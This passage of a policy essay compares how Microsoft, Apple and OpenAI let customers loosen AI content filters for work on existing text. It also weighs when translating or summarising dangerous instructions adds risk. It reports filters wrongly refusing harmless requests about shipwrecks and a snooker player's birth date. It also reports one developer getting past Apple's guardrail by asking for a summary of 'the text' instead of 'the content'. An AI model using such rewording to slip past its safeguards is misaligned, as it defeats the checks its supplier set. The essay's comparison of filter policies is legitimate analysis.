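The switch covers only text. A lawyer can get a summary of a doctor's description of an injury, but the ordinary filter still applies to images. Microsoft contradicts itself about agents. It tells administrators that the default filters stay in place for agents, but tells users that the switch also works in Microsoft's own agents. The policy also applies only to Copilot Chat, so a person who opens Copilot through another button may still meet the default filter.

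*SharePoint Agent and Responsible AI in Mental Health Support* describes how its author and a colleague, Lee Ford, wanted to build a virtual mental health first-aider as an agent in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The built-in filter treated self-harm as a forbidden category and they couldn't adjust it, so they had to look for ways to make the agent helpful without triggering the filter. A mental health first-aider needs to be able to discuss self-harm, but a supplier has reason to be cautious about an unsupervised agent that advises people in crisis.

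Nobody can turn off Copilot's protections against prompt injection, copyright infringement, biological weapons and harmful images. These protections address very different risks. Help with a biological weapon could kill thousands of people who never used Copilot, while prompt injection mostly threatens the customer. A copyright mistake can lead to a lawsuit against Microsoft, which tells its own employees that Superman and Disney princesses are off limits (Microsoft). The list therefore probably reflects who would bear the consequences of a mistake as well as how serious they would be.

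Microsoft also warns that responses generated with the protection off can break its code of conduct for AI services. A police force that uses the switch as intended could therefore produce text that Microsoft's rules forbid. Microsoft would do better to write the exemption into the code of conduct, so that customers know they may keep text they produce with the protection off.

### Apple's setting for existing text

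Apple lets the developer of each app choose how strict the guardrails on its on-device model are. *SystemLanguageModel*, Apple's documentation for the model, describes guardrails as controls that "flag sensitive content from model input and output". The developer selects them in the code that creates the model. The default setting blocks anything the guardrails flag. A looser setting, "permissiveContentTransformations", is meant for work on existing text. The Apple employee who recommended it for news summaries also warned that it isn't appropriate for every app and that the model may refuse anyway. People who use the app can't choose the setting unless the developer adds that option.

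This fits how Apple writes policies for its own features. According to Learn Prompting's *Apple's Ethical AI*, Apple restricts open-ended tools tightly and is more permissive with tools that follow precise instructions. Apple also expects developers to take responsibility for the result. In the developer talk *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), Apple's staff suggest adding lists of banned keywords or even training an extra classifier. Developers can make the filter as strict as they like, but they have only this one way to loosen it.

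This setting works only for plain text, a limit the snooker app ran into, and Apple's more capable cloud model doesn't have it. The developer whose app met refusals about sunken warships reported in the same post on *Foundation Models* that the cloud model answered correctly about the *Yongala*, which sank in a cyclone, but that 14 repeat attempts at the refused requests all failed. The on-device model with the permissive setting never refused, but it made up facts.

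An invented depth could hurt a diver, but it is hard to see how the real depth of a wreck that tourists visit could hurt anybody. The looser filter worked as intended, but Apple had attached it to a model that couldn't do the task. The developer partly solved the problem by having the app ask the cloud model to fill in fixed fields, and four of the six extraction requests then returned correct values. With the on-device model, fixed fields instead bring back the strict filter, so a developer can't learn a general rule from either model.

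The maker of DoomMail, an email app, reported in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* that the solution was to ask the model to summarise "the text" instead of "the content". If that works reliably, the filter is reacting partly to how the developer describes the task, which doesn't change how dangerous the emails are.

### Do transformation tasks deserve looser rules?

Apple's setting and OpenAI's exemption for user-supplied text both rest on the idea that a person who already has a text gains little from a tidier copy. The idea works well for a crime novel or a witness statement. Dangerous instructions are the hardest case, because the model adds much more in some "transformation" tasks than in others.

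| Task on a set of weapon-making instructions | What the model adds |
|---|---|
| Changing the file format | Nothing |
| Correcting the spelling | Usually nothing, unless a misspelling hid which chemical was meant |
| Translating into the user's language | Access for a person who couldn't read the original |
| Correcting a quantity | Knowledge that the writer lacked |
| Summarising 50 papers as one procedure | The choice and order of the steps, which may be the hardest part |

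Translation is the best counterexample. A person who has a 40-page protocol in a language they can't read doesn't have the knowledge in it. Free translation software can produce a rough version, but it makes mistakes in technical instructions, and when the procedure is dangerous, those mistakes protect other people. A strong model that understands the subject may notice that a step makes no sense and translate what the writer must have meant. That goes beyond the exemption, since OpenAI forbids its assistant to clarify or correct harmful instructions, but the model can do it while translating, without being asked.

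A summary can add even more. If someone uploads 50 published papers and the model produces a working procedure that appears in none of them, it has done the part that previously required an expert. The request still looks like an ordinary transformation because the user supplied all the source text.

According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's one absolute limit is that the assistant must not transform sexual content involving minors, even if the user supplied it. The assistant may transform text from the class that includes dangerous information, as long as it doesn't clarify or correct it. The difference makes sense because a sexualised text about a child is harmful in itself, and another copy adds to the harm. A weapon recipe does harm only if somebody can use it, so what matters is whether the model makes it more usable.

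The threshold, C / (C + H), varies widely between texts. Suppose a wrongful refusal wastes one hour of the user's time, and blocking a dangerous translation prevents harm equal to a million lost hours. The company should then refuse whenever the chance of danger is above about one in a million. Refusing to shorten a statement about an assault prevents almost no harm, so almost no level of suspicion would justify it.

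Suppliers can reasonably apply looser rules to existing text by default, while still checking what the model adds on a short list of subjects. These checks will sometimes block an arms inspector who has good reason to need a translation. A professional exemption, like those suppliers offer security testers, would suit the inspector better than a general rule.

### Where the positions part

Even Cloudflare gave up neutrality when lives seemed to be at stake, and Microsoft lets customers turn off the violence filter but not the one for biological weapons. The disagreement about severity is mostly over who may add to the list of exceptions. Supporters of neutral services fear that a list that begins with weapons will end with politics, and GitHub's list of blocked words is some evidence that this can happen. Critics of Apple's 2021 plan to scan photographs for child sexual abuse material had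 the same fear. Supporters of supplier control think a company that can't make any exceptions will eventually help someone commit a terrible crime. The woman who sued Apple for dropping its plan was a victim of the abuse they want to prevent.

Alternatives matter most to people who favour customer or user control, because a supplier's right to refuse does little harm where users can easily switch. OpenAI opposes AI whose control is "concentrated in the hands of a few" and publishes its Model Spec so that people can understand and help shape the rules. Publishing the rules helps people choose between suppliers only if there are several.

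Much of the rest depends on who is harmed by errors. A supplier is hurt by errors that make headlines, but not by those that leave an app's user in distress without a crisis banner, as the makers of one sec reported. A customer is inconvenienced when a summary is blocked, but doesn't suffer the harm that an unfiltered model might do to strangers. Whoever sets the rules is likely to give too little weight to mistakes that harm other people, so each position looks best to those who have been harmed by somebody else's mistakes.

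Large customers can push some of the burden back onto the provider. Anthropic designed its new data arrangements with more than 100 organisations, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system, and announced them within three months of Fable 5's release. By contrast, the developer of the snooker app had to ask on a public forum how to display Judd Trump's date of birth.
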